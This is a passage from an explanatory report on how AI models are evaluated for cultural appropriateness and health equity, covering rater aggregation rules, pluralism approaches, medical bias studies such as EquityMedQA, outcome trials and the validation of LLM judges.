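*KSAFE-MM* (2026), a test of how models handle Korean cultural risks in text and images, shows how much the rule for combining verdicts can change a score. Two language models judged whether attempts to get harmful output from 12 models, including one of the judges, had succeeded. On one part of the test, the average success rate was 30.9% if either judge's verdict was enough and 13.8% if both had to agree. The same models were ranked most and least vulnerable under every rule, so the choice of rule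 mattered for applying a pass mark but hardly at all for choosing the safest model. The choice between any-vote and majority rules also matters in a medical study in the next section.

Rankings are less stable across different groups of judges. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 models in conversation. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In Britain, it ranked second and tenth among the same age groups.

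Giving each group equal weight stops a large group from outweighing small ones, but *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) warns that the score then depends on how the evaluators define the groups. If they split group C into two halves that each object at 80%, the mean rises from 43% to 52.5% and the company rejects the response, even though no ratings have changed. If they split group A instead, the mean falls to 35%.

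Another way to treat groups equally is to give each one a single verdict. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) used the most common score within each group and found the same trends with medians or means. In the worked example, though, groups A and B would both accept the response and outvote C, and the objections from 40% of B would not affect the result.

Weighting by expected users estimates how many of the people who receive a response will object to it. Petrova and colleagues similarly used census figures to weight their results to match the populations of the two countries. A census only approximates a product's users, because residents may not use it. But if a product serves a community badly and its members stop using it, weighting by users gives their objections less weight.

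Weights can also make a score look more precise than it is. In the example, about three quarters of the 54% comes from the ratings of ten people in group C, and the margin of error is about ±14 percentage points, so the company can't tell whether the true figure is above its limit.

Jury learning, a related method, makes the weights easy to see. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, explains that evaluators choose the make-up of an imaginary jury and estimate how it would judge the content. A jury of ten that matched the company's users would have two members from A, three from B and five from C, and about 5.4 of them would object. People can challenge that make-up more easily than they can challenge a pooled vote, where the weights depend on who signed up.

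The worst-off-group rule best protects a group that the others would outvote, but is sensitive to noise. Suppose ten groups of ten raters judge a response, and 20% of people in every group would object. There is a 72% chance that at least one group will show an objection rate of 40% or more. The rule also gives the strictest group a veto. Saakyan and colleagues warn that always siding with the group that calls something unsafe could lead to censorship or to models that refuse harmless requests.

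Keeping the full distribution avoids all these losses, which is why the DICES dataset of chatbot conversations includes every rating. Each group needs its own distribution, because a pooled figure, such as an overall accuracy score, can hide opposite results in different groups. Each distribution also needs enough raters to be informative. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* uses posts with three labels each and acknowledges that one person misreading a post could produce a two-to-one split.

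Even with the distribution of ratings, the company still has to decide whether to send the response. Wu and Bodhwani say that none of the pooled, equal-group and worst-group averages "is universally correct", and that the choice should depend on what the evaluator claims to measure. In practice, the company can choose based on who will read the output. If only people in group C will read it, their 80% is the relevant figure. If everyone will read it, the user-weighted rate predicts the number of complaints, and the worst-off group's rate shows whether they will come mainly from one community. The pooled rate is useful only if the raters were recruited to match the audience.

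### A post about Uganda

Weights can't settle a disagreement in which one group's norm requires what another group's norm forbids. Saakyan and colleagues give the example of a post in CREHate, the hate-speech dataset, that wishes Uganda well for fighting back against "violent homosexuality & the grooming". Eleven of 15 raters from countries with secular and self-expression values judged it harmful, as did one of five raters from countries with secular and survival values. Pooling these 20 raters makes the post harmful (60%), while weighting the two groups equally makes it acceptable (47%).

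The ratings of this post are weak evidence of a cultural difference. If the two groups had the same views, chance would still produce a gap this large about 11% of the time, and Saakyan and colleagues chose the post as an illustration. All the dataset's raters in the second group also shared one ethnicity. According to *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023), the labels came from Australia, Britain, the United States, Singapore and South Africa. The dataset had no group of Ugandan raters, either supporters of their government's position or people targeted by it.

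The wider conflict is well documented. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, cite surveys in which majorities reject homosexuality across much of the Middle East, North Africa and sub-Saharan Africa. The countries with such majorities together have well over two billion adults, and 67 countries criminalize consensual same-sex relations.

Most differences in manners don't create a conflict of this kind. A model can use honorifics with a Javanese supervisor and first names with an American one without making either reader worse off. Norms conflict when the same text reaches both groups, or when one group's norm concerns how other people may be treated. The Uganda post meets both conditions. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write a similar post for a public page.

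### Following the local norm

One answer is for the model to do what most people in the user's country would find acceptable. Saakyan and colleagues suggest a version of this, in which a model's behaviour depends on where a company deploys it, as an alternative to always siding with the group that objects. The case for this is strongest where outsiders would otherwise impose their own taste. For example, a developer in California has no obvious authority to decide what Ugandans may say about their own laws.

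The strongest objection is that dissenters live under the local norm too, including gay Ugandans and the relatives and neighbours who disagree with it. Wu and Bodhwani note that a model can reproduce what people present as a country's dominant norm without reflecting substantial disagreement inside the country. Evaluators can repeat this mistake if they ask whether "Ugandan raters" approve and report only the majority view. Raters who would be in danger if they answered honestly may also keep quiet or stay out of the pool, which makes the norm look more widely shared than it is.

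"Local norm" can also mean either what people commonly do or what they approve of. Kazeev and Phan cite a survey in which about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that people often get jobs through personal connections. A model that learned to help people get jobs this way would follow local practice, but many of the people surveyed may resent the practice and take part only because they have to.

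### Holding a common floor

Kazeev and Phan argue for minimum standards that apply everywhere, with room for cultural differences beyond them. The standards are competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. By lawfulness they mean predictable rules that apply to everyone, not obedience to every statute. Beyond these standards, a model should adapt its language, manners and assumptions to the user, as well as its advice on questions where reasonable people differ, such as family duty and independence. They think a model that reproduced each group's typical prejudices would only offer a choice of biases.

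Critics object that the floor comes from one culture, the modern West, and that calling it universal hides this. Kazeev and Phan accept that their defence comes from a tradition, but reply that each part of the floor is judged by something other than popularity. Accuracy, for instance, is judged by the facts, and competence by results.

That reply is reasonable for accuracy, but the floor would still allow content that Kazeev and Phan want it to exclude. Accuracy could rule out the original post if the post means that gay people are violent or prey on children, but it wouldn't rule out a calm post that praised the same laws and made no factual claims. Kazeev and Phan say that values such as gender roles have no external benchmark, and that a model should adapt to the user when no benchmark settles a matter and neither side violates the floor. That test seems to allow the calm post, although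 they present the rejection of homosexuality as an example of what pluralism should not accommodate.

A floor based on human rights would settle more cases. Kazeev and Phan note that other writers, including Iason Gabriel and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, have grounded such limits in human rights or in public deliberation. A right to equal treatment protects a gay Ugandan no matter how many neighbours disagree. But its defenders can't support it with a measurement, as they could an accuracy floor. They have to argue that the right is justified even where most people reject it, and accept that a company enforcing it is taking a moral position. Kazeev and Phan suggest that developers publish the floor, give reasons for it and let affected communities challenge it. These steps would be even more important for a floor based on human rights.

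### Presenting several views

A third approach is for the model to describe the range of positions people hold. Researchers call this Overton pluralism, after the "Overton window" of views a society considers reasonable. *Positive Alignment* (2026) similarly calls for systems that can represent several conceptions of a good life and reason about the trade-offs between them. This approach treats dissenters better than majority rule does, because the answer can include views that lack majority support.

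Wu and Bodhwani explain how to test whether a model describes people's views well. Coverage is the share of the views people hold that the model mentions, and validity is the share of the views the model mentions that people hold. If people in Uganda hold five positions on the law, and a model lists four positions of which three are among those five, its coverage is 60% and its validity is 75%. Both measures are necessary because a model could raise its coverage by listing as many opinions as possible. Wu and Bodhwani found four studies of this approach that met their review's criteria, and none tested it separately by country or subgroup, so there is little evidence that models can describe a particular community's views well.

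The main objection is that somebody has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include. Presenting the punishment of gay people as one side of a balanced debate treats their freedom as negotiable, while leaving that view out misrepresents what many people think. Some tasks also allow only one outcome. A moderator must either keep the Uganda post or remove it, and a user who asked for a post hasn't asked for a survey of opinion. *Positive Alignment* acknowledges that when values are fundamentally opposed, designing the system means making a moral choice.

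### Letting the user choose

The last option is to let users tell the model which perspective to adopt, which Wu and Bodhwani call steerable pluralism. A conservative pastor and a gay activist in Kampala could then each get help that fits their views, and the company wouldn't have to guess those views from their location. This approach is hard to improve on for private matters such as religious advice or the tone of a family letter.

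Letting users choose the perspective works less well when other people bear the consequences. For example, the gay people who read the Uganda post had no say in the perspective the user chose for it. Many users also never change a setting, so the company still has to choose a default.

The model may not deliver the perspective the user chose, either. Suppose 60% of a group supports a policy. A model gives supportive answers 90% of the time with no instructions, and 20% of the time when told to answer as a member of the group. The instruction moves its answers from 30 points too high to 40 points too low, which is further from the group's views. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend measuring whether steering brings a model closer to what people in the group say. They also recommend including questions on which groups agree, since a model that gives different answers for those groups is relying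 on stereotypes.

A company will probably need to combine all of these answers. It makes sense to follow local norms on matters of form, let users choose when the effects are limited to them, and present several views when somebody asks about a public controversy. But when a text could harm people who didn't request it, a floor has to take priority. Under such a policy, the chatbot would decline to write that gay people are violent, but would explain Uganda's laws and the arguments Ugandans make for and against them. Whether it should write the calm post praising those laws depends on how high the company sets the floor, which it can't determine by collecting more ratings.

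### What a report should state

Because the rule can reverse the decision, evaluators should choose the rule and the limit before they see any ratings. They can also publish the results under other rules, as *KSAFE-MM* did, so that readers can see whether the decision depends on the rule. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) defends keeping several conflicting measures of fairness, citing the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's argument that some human values can't be reconciled. But a company that publishes several scores still needs to say which one it will use to make the decision.

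Each group's result should come with the number of raters and an interval. In the table below, the company sets a limit of 30% for every group. A response passes if a group's whole interval is below the limit and is blocked if the whole interval is above it.

| Group | Raters | Objecting | 95% interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 10% | 5% to 19% | Passes |
| B | 20 | 40% | 22% to 61% | Needs more raters |
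| C | 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% | Blocked |

Objections are so common in group C that ten raters are enough to block the response, but 20 raters are too few to decide for group B. The intervals account only for chance variation and assume that the raters resemble a random sample of their group, so the report should also state how the evaluators found the raters. Wu and Bodhwani's minimum standard includes this, along with how the evaluators obtained the model's responses and which measure supports each claim.

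A report should list groups with few or no raters separately, because readers can easily mistake missing ratings for approval, and a handful of raters can easily miss a minority's objections. A report on the Uganda post should state that it includes no Ugandan raters and no separate result for gay raters. CREHate recorded raters' sexual orientation, so someone could at least check the data for gay raters' ratings.

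The decision to release a model covers many responses, and averaging over them can hide the bad ones. An average objection rate of 10% might mean that a tenth of the group objects to every response, or that the whole group objects to one response in ten. A report should therefore give both the average and the number of responses that most members of at least one group reject.

The conditions that block release should be specific enough for an outsider to check. For the condolence messages in Java, the company might refuse to release a model in any of these cases:

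- A majority of Muslim, Christian or other raters with a shared faith rejects more than 2 of 100 messages.
- Any message insults the family or the dead person's religion, and a second panel from that religion confirms it.
- A religious group that the company expects to serve has fewer than 30 raters.

How many failures to allow is a judgement about harm, so a company that suggests recipes could reasonably allow more than one that writes to the bereaved. If managers release a model that fails one of its conditions, the report should name the condition, the group affected and the person who approved the exception.

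## Measuring effects on equity

A company could meet all of those release conditions and still not know whether its model leaves some groups worse off than others, because equity depends on what happens to people and raters judge only texts. *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) uses the World Health Organization's definition of health equity, which is the absence of "unfair, avoidable or remediable" differences in health between groups. Few people would call it unfair that older people break more hips than younger ones. But it would be unfair if patients who speak a minority language recovered less well from a broken hip because nobody had explained their exercises in words they understood.

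### Bias, quality and outcomes

Evaluators who study equity can measure bias in a model's outputs, differences in quality between groups, or differences in what happens to people, and each of these requires different data.

| Measurement | Example of a finding | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in an output | An answer about heart disease repeats a stereotype | Responses and people to rate them, or pairs of prompts that differ only in the group they mention |
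| Gap in quality | A model is right 90% of the time in one language and 80% in another | Comparable requests from each group, and one standard for scoring the responses |
| Gap in outcomes | After reading a model's advice, one group takes the wrong dose more often | Real users, their group, a record of what happened to them, and a comparison without the model |

A finding of one kind doesn't establish the others. It's possible that nobody acts on a biased answer, and a mediocre answer may still help people who previously had no advice.

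### The medical equity study

Pfohl and colleagues provide the most complete worked example of measuring bias in outputs. They tested Med-PaLM 2, a medical language model that Google introduced in 2023, so their figures are out of date, but other evaluators can still use their method.

To write the criteria, the researchers asked nine US experts in fields such as law, housing and public education what harms a medical chatbot might cause and to whom. They also consulted five physicians, ran pilot studies and read the model's failed answers. These failures led them to add a criterion for answers that accept a prejudiced premise. The final list has six dimensions of bias.

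| Dimension | Example |
|---|---|
| Inaccuracy for some groups | An answer on joint health says that young people aren't at risk |
| Exclusion of some groups | An answer about incontinence discusses only women who have given birth |
| Stereotyping | An answer about a "strong" patient who chooses an unmedicated birth uses a stereotypical term for such people |
| Omission of structural causes | An answer says that doctors diagnose one group's cancers later, but doesn't mention the group's poorer access to diagnosis |
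| Failure to challenge a biased premise | An answer lists risk factors for heart disease and repeats the slur in the question |
| Unequal withholding of help | The model describes malaria symptoms well for one group and refuses to answer for another |

Some of these biases appear only when raters compare answers, so the researchers wrote three rubrics. A rater using the independent rubric reads one answer and reports any bias, its severity and its dimensions. A rater using the pairwise rubric compares two answers to the same question and says which is more biased, or that they are equal. The counterfactual rubric covers answers to two questions that differ only in a detail such as the patient's race or location.

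The questions came from EquityMedQA, a collection of seven new datasets with 4,619 examples in total. Most are adversarial, meaning their writers designed them to provoke failures.

| Set | Size | Content |
|---|---|---|
| OMAQ | 182 questions | Openly hostile or muddled questions, many with a false or offensive premise |
| EHAI | 300 questions | Well-meaning questions on subjects with known health disparities in the United States |
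| FBRT-Manual | 150 questions | Questions that people aimed at failures they had seen in Med-PaLM 2 |
| FBRT-LLM | 3,558 questions (661 used) | Med-PaLM 2's own variations on questions it had answered with bias |
| TRINDS | 106 questions | Tropical and infectious diseases in the regions where they occur |
| CC-Manual | 123 pairs | Counterfactual pairs that people wrote |
| CC-LLM | 200 pairs | Counterfactual pairs that Med-PaLM 2 wrote |

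The researchers analysed 17,099 ratings from 11 physicians, 9 health equity experts and 262 US consumers with no professional training in either field.

### What the raters found and missed

Equity experts reported bias in 12.6% of answers to EquityMedQA's adversarial questions, which were designed to elicit it, compared with 3.0% of answers to ordinary health questions. As with red-teaming, the higher rate doesn't measure how often ordinary users get biased answers.

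Physicians and equity experts agreed closely on the adversarial sets but not on a mixed set of 140 ordinary questions and 100 from OMAQ.

| Questions | Bias reported by physicians | Bias reported by equity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed set | 7.8% | 22.0% |
| EquityMedQA | 14.1% | 12.6% |

Even where their totals were close, physicians and equity experts reported different problems. In EHAI, for example, equity experts reported more inaccuracy and exclusion than physicians did. Consumers, who rated only the mixed set, reported more bias than either expert group. Younger consumers reported more than older ones, and Black consumers reported more than white ones. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that consumers may have a wider range of perspectives, or may report bias as a precaution when a question needs expertise they lack.

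The differences between rater groups also depended on the aggregation rule. The any-vote rule widened them, and a majority vote narrowed them.

In the pairwise comparisons, raters usually saw no difference in bias between Med-PaLM 2 and its predecessor, Med-PaLM. On ordinary questions, equity experts judged Med-PaLM 2 less biased in 19.3% of pairs and Med-PaLM less biased in 2.0%. For physicians, the figures were 2.9% and 1.1%, so an evaluator who used only physicians could easily have concluded that bias had hardly changed.

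The most worrying result came from nine questions about racial myths in medicine, taken from an earlier study by Omiye and colleagues. Five physicians and five equity experts read each answer. Med-PaLM 2 repeated the false claim that Black and white patients differ in skin thickness, and only one physician and one equity expert reported bias. Most raters also accepted answers that recommended a race-adjusted formula for kidney function, although the newer, recommended formulas don't adjust for race.

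Most of the EquityMedQA answers received only one rating from each expert group. If each rater independently has a 20% chance of noticing an error, three raters would catch it 49% of the time when one vote is enough, but only 10% of the time when a majority is required. The bias rates in the study are therefore probably too low, as Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge. They mention fatigue as a possible cause. The median equity expert rated 710 items, and a typical item took just over a minute.

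Evaluators can measure how often raters miss errors by adding answers with known errors to the task and counting how many each rater catches. If raters catch 40% of these planted errors and report a bias rate of 10%, the true rate could be closer to 25%, provided the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones and raters raise few false alarms.

Raters' attitudes to patients may also affect their scores. In *A Clinician-Centered Evaluation Framework for Large Language Models in Patient Education*, Austria, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose an untested method in which clinicians score a model's advice and then answer questions about how they regard the condition it concerns, such as obesity or opioid addiction. Evaluators could then check whether clinicians with a low regard for a condition score advice about it differently.

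### When the right answer should change

Counterfactual rating can expose unequal treatment, but only if the evaluator knows whether the patients being compared should get the same answer. Suppose a model estimates kidney function for a Black patient and a white patient whose test results and other details are identical. The estimates should be the same. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity* (Okwei, 2026) cites evidence that race-adjusted formulas overestimate kidney function in Black patients and so delay their access to transplant waiting lists.

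Suppose a patient in rural Uganda and a patient in Oslo both describe the same fever and chills. A good answer would raise malaria immediately with the Ugandan patient and ask the Oslo patient about recent travel. If the model gave both patients the Oslo answer, it would treat them identically but put the Ugandan patient in danger.

Under the counterfactual rubric, raters decide whether the ideal answers differ, whether the actual answers differ, and whether the pair shows bias. Different combinations of these judgments call for different responses.

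| | The model's answers are alike | The model's answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| The ideal answers are the same | Treatment is equal, though both answers may be wrong | Bias is likely |
| The ideal answers differ | The model may have ignored something relevant | Raters need to check each answer against that patient's needs |

For CC-Manual, physicians reported bias in 12.7% of pairs and equity experts in 18.3%. When raters thought the ideal answers were the same, they reported more bias in pairs whose actual answers differed. When they thought the ideal answers should differ, reported bias had no clear relationship to how similar the actual answers were. Equity experts were more likely than physicians to say that the ideal answers differed, so deciding whether answers should differ also involves judgement.

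More recent studies have used counterfactual pairs without human raters. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study in which Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that changed the patient's identity but not the clinical facts. The models recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients about six to seven times as often as for others. They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes.

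The relevant identities vary by country. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models for differences by sex, ethnicity, education, income and health insurance. For example, one model, Qwen, gave lower estimates of women's need for pain medication than of men's.

Pairs can also be made from real records. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took descriptions of the needs of 617 older people from a London council's social care records, created a male and a female version of each, and had four models summarize them. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences. Google's Gemma emphasized men's physical and mental health problems more than women's, and played down women's needs more often than men's. Social workers who rely on such summaries might give women less help, but Rickman didn't measure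 what services anyone received.

Rickman also tested three programs for scoring the tone of a text. One gave different scores to the original male and female records, which were identical apart from gender, so he didn't use it. He had to leave out records that mentioned domestic violence or a mastectomy, because changing the person's gender would have changed the situation. Counterfactual pairs can therefore miss the cases in which a person's identity matters most.

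### Gaps in quality between groups

Evaluators measure gaps in quality by comparing how well a model serves each group. In *Promoting health equity through linguistic justice*, Han, Richardson and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to translate 442 Chinese and English medical exam questions into four other languages. The average accuracy of four models was 10.29% lower in Arabic, 7.24% lower in Bengali, 4.64% lower in Hindi and 0.73% lower in Portuguese than in the original languages. Some of the lost accuracy may reflect GPT-4o's translation errors. One of the four models was the much older GPT-3.5, and current models may have smaller gaps.

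Patients notice things that exam scores don't measure. *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns* found that some of Gemini's Turkish answers were cut off, and that pooling scores across languages had hidden this. The models' Turkish answers were also colder, less personal and more paternalistic than their English ones.

A separate accuracy score for each language can hide answers that apply the wrong country's rules. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) tested chatbots with questions about public rules and services that didn't name a country. The language of the question influenced which country's rules the chatbot assumed. A Polish worker in Germany who asks in Polish about sick pay might therefore get a correct account of Polish law. This answer would count as correct in a test of Polish answers, although it could cost the worker money.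 Evaluators who test answers about public services should check them against the rules where users live, and include migrants as a group.

Testing with real users can reveal gaps between groups that prepared questions miss. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), people in four countries used a GPT-4o customer-service agent for tasks such as returning an order. In the United States, the agent completed 50.6% of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second comes from only 22 participants.

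The gap between the two US groups remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. Because they selected participants by race and dialect together, the study can't separate the effects of the two. Differences between young adults in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria were smaller and not statistically significant, so an evaluation that compared only countries would have missed the largest gap.

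The researchers also tested whether language models could simulate the customers, which is much cheaper than recruiting people. Across levels of task difficulty, success rates with simulated customers differed from those with real people by an average of 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English. The average difference was largest, at 20.3 points, for speakers of African American English, whom the agent also served worst.

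### The same advice can help some people and harm others

Equally good advice can lead to unequal outcomes. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports an experiment that gave randomly chosen small-business owners in Kenya access to an adviser based on GPT-4. The adviser had no detectable average effect on revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have gained over 15%.

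The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, so the difference seems to have come from which advice they followed. Raters who read the conversations probably wouldn't have found bias or a gap in quality, so the harm could be found only by measuring what happened to the businesses. The groups weren't cultural, but the same thing could happen wherever some groups have less of the knowledge needed to recognize bad advice.

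Studies in education have found gains in both directions. *Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) studied a first-year economics course at a UK university. Students received tutor-checked, AI-generated podcasts, questions and study guides for only one half of the course. The researchers compared the gap in marks between the two halves with the gap a year earlier, when neither half had such materials. The materials were associated with an average gain of 2.34 marks out of 50, about three quarters of which came from the lowest fifth of marks.

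That study wasn't randomized, and students may have taken revision time away from the other half of the course. The average gain also weakened when the researchers removed the lowest marks from the earlier year, although the drop in marks below an important grade boundary remained. Dang and Nguyen argue that having a tutor check the materials helps weaker students because they are less able to spot errors themselves. This is plausible, but no group received unchecked materials, so the extra materials alone may have produced the gain.

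*Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) reports a randomized experiment with 318 university students. Students from higher-ranked universities or with more prior knowledge tended to gain more from an AI assistant, apparently because they used it more actively and critically.

Whether an evaluation shows a benefit can also depend on when the outcome is measured. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial with 839 high-school students in Türkiye. Students with ordinary access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems than the control group, but scored 0.19 standard deviations lower on a later exam taken without it. A version instructed to act as a tutor largely avoided this loss.

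### What is missing in health care and public services

Trials of deployed medical systems have begun to report outcomes, but they seldom report them for the groups that matter most for equity. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya, in which 103 clinicians were randomly assigned to work with or without advice from GPT-4o. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the system and 2.0% of patients whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the system, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

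The researchers found no evidence that the effect varied by age, sex or time of consultation. Their table of patient characteristics doesn't include language, income or ethnicity, and all the clinics belonged to one private urban network. Even if they had recorded ethnicity, a group making up 10% of the patients would have had only about 20 treatment failures in total, with and without the system, which is too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

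Similar problems affect research on AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the doctor's notes. *Ambient scribe in general practice* (van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues, 2026) reports on 535 consultations observed in the Netherlands before and after 12 doctors began using a scribe. Doctors reported that summaries tended to be worse when patients switched between languages. Interviews with 48 patients revealed no differences by age, ethnicity or education. But the researchers hadn't invited some patients because of a language barrier, so the study left out some of the people most likely to have had trouble.

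*Beyond Time Saved* notes that most published evaluations of AI scribes cover English-speaking patients in simple consultations. Such evaluations can miss errors that arise when patients need interpreters. In simulated visits in English and Spanish, *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* found that scribes copied interpreters' mistakes into the medical notes.

Okwei reviewed research on digital health published up to the end of 2025 and found that outcome studies of language models for translation or multilingual communication with patients were largely absent. The review also cites a count in which only 5 of 84 studies of surgical decision support included any equity analysis. One encouraging study in the review found that automated symptom monitoring with follow-up by clinicians reduced symptoms more among non-white and lower-income patients, though the follow-up may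 have been as important as the software.

None of these health studies shows whether a deployed language model has narrowed or widened a health gap between language, income or ethnic groups. For public services, Rickman's study and the audit of assumed jurisdictions examined what models wrote, but not how it affected the people who might depend on it. This evidence therefore doesn't support claims that language models already reduce or increase inequity.

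### A study that would measure impact

Suppose a hospital wants a model to write discharge instructions in each patient's preferred language. Before the study begins, the hospital should name the groups it will compare, ask patients which language they prefer, and decide how large a difference would matter. Choosing the groups afterwards would let it report whichever comparison looked best.

The hospital also needs a comparison without the model, so it could randomly assign patients to receive either the usual instructions or the model's, with a clinician checking both. The usual instructions may be very poor for some groups. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* cites a US study in which only 8% of patients who preferred a language other than English received instructions in that language. An imperfect translation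 could greatly help the other 92%.

The invented figures below show the share of patients who, two days after going home, can say which medicines to take and when to seek help.

| Preferred language | Usual instructions | Model's instructions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority language | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
| Minority language | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| Gap between groups | 40 points | 30 points | |

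The comparison shows that the model narrowed the gap from 40 points to 30. Researchers who studied only the model's instructions would find the 30-point gap and might blame the model for it. If the minority's figure had risen only to 35%, both groups would still have gained, but the gap would have grown to 45 points.

Comprehension is a practical first outcome because evaluators can measure it within days. In *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, 341 adults recruited online answered questions about a letter's diagnosis, treatment, tests and follow-up. The median score was 4 for the GPT-4 letter and 2 for the conventional one. The researchers also measured health literacy, which would let an evaluator check whether people with low health literacy benefited. They assigned letters by whether a person's age was odd or even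 instead of randomly, and a new study should randomize.

Another outcome is whether people seek the right care. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* shows how to test this before deployment. Its 1,298 UK participants read medical scenarios and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, with or without a language model's help. The researchers compared their choices with physicians' choices. After deployment, the hospital could check whether patients with warning signs came back in time and whether others made needless visits.

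The hospital should also count the errors that patients act on. Suppose 4% of letters in the majority language and 6% in the minority language give a wrong dose. Suppose also that a quarter of the affected majority-language patients take that dose, but half of the affected minority-language patients do, because they find it harder to check with a pharmacist. Then 1% of majority-language patients and 3% of minority-language patients take a wrong dose. The error rate is 1.5 times as high for the minority, but these patients are three times as likely to take a wrong dose. A clinician who finds such an error has to warn the patient at once, so researchers should use imaginary scenarios to study reactions to wrong advice.

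Measuring differences between groups requires large samples. With 200 patients in each of the four cells of the table, the 95% margin of error for the change in the gap is about 13 points, so the study couldn't distinguish the 10-point narrowing from chance. It would need about 650 patients per cell, or 2,600 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting a change that size. With the same 800 patients, the study could estimate the average gain to within about 6 points, which helps explain why trials often report only averages. If the minority language is rare, the hospital will have to recruit a larger share of its speakers or work with other hospitals.

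The analysis should include every patient the hospital assigned to receive the model's instructions, even those who never opened them. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) found that people used a major free chatbot disproportionately in English, so a study of willing users could leave out the people a system fails to reach. Follow-up calls should be in each patient's language, with an interpreter if necessary.

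By the time such a trial ends, the hospital may have switched to a newer model. Whenever the model changes, the hospital can repeat the comprehension test with a small random sample from each group, and run another full trial if the gap appears to have grown.

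## Using language models as judges of cultural appropriateness

Having people redo the ratings every time a model changes is expensive, so many evaluators use an LLM judge instead. This is worthwhile only if the judge's scores resemble those of the people it replaces. In 2026, several research teams measured how closely the two sets of scores match in cultural evaluations.

### What a judge saves and what it has to show

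Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026), in *CuBEs*, report what they spent on human labels and language models in a project testing how models behave with users in different countries. They paid about $3,000 for 1,860 human labels, or $1.63 each, plus $2,360 for two pilots. They spent $1,300 in total on language models, which covered simulating and scoring about 9,100 conversations, or at most 14 cents each.

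A model judge also works quickly, doesn't tire, and can rescore old outputs when someone rewords a criterion. But it can score the same story differently on each run, so in *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) ran each judge three times and averaged the scores. In *JuICE*, the share of errors that one model found had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across four wordings of the same instructions.

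Before a judge replaces raters, evaluators have to show that it agrees with them about as well as they agree with each other. They can do this by comparing the judge's score with the human ceiling, which is how often a typical rater matches the majority of the other raters. If a judge matches the majority of raters on 75% of messages, that is poor when the human ceiling is 95% but very good when it is 70%.

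*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a rule for deciding whether a language model judge can replace human raters. The test leaves out each rater in turn and checks whether the judge or the omitted rater better matches the remaining raters, with a small allowance for the judge because it is cheaper. The judge may replace the raters if it wins at least half of these comparisons. The method requires the same raters to label every item, which many studies can't arrange.

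In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) remove that requirement. Their test draws three human ratings for each item, replaces one with the judge's rating, and recalculates agreement, usually with Krippendorff's alpha. After many random repetitions, the judge passes if the swap almost certainly increases disagreement by less than 10%. They tested 18 judges on 20 datasets, and the judges passed in 71 of 201 pairings (35%). Using the best of five prompting methods for each pairing raised the pass rate to 47%, though five attempts also give a judge more chances to pass by luck.

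A judge can pass this test without reflecting a minority's views. In the earlier Java example, the 10 Christians among 60 raters reject 100 of the 500 messages that everyone else accepts. Suppose a judge always gives the other 50 raters' answer. Because it never gives the minority's answer, swapping it in raises alpha from 0.84 to 0.88, and it passes. Omar and colleagues therefore suggest running the test separately within each group. Among the Christian raters alone, this judge would lower alpha from 1 to 0.70 and fail.

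### Judges miss the errors that take interpretation

*JuICE* is the most direct test of whether judges can find cultural errors in text. Native speakers and two language models marked errors in its 1,050 responses, and 7,470 errors remained after the human check. The researchers then had ten models mark errors in the same responses. A mark counted as correct if it overlapped enough with an error in the dataset.

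Two figures describe the result. Precision is the share of a judge's marks that are correct, and recall is the share of the real errors that it finds. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The best judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55% of the errors in the dataset (recall), and 46% of its marks matched one of those errors (precision), which gives an F1 of 0.51. Some of the other marks may have been justified, since the dataset includes only errors that every human checker accepted.

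Earlier versions of some of these judges had helped to find the errors, which could have given those judges an advantage. The researchers therefore repeated the test with only the errors that people had found, and no judge caught more than 48% of them. The best F1 on this set was 0.26. That figure is probably too low, because the test would count a real error as a false alarm if only a model had originally found it.

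The six best judges did worst on thick errors.

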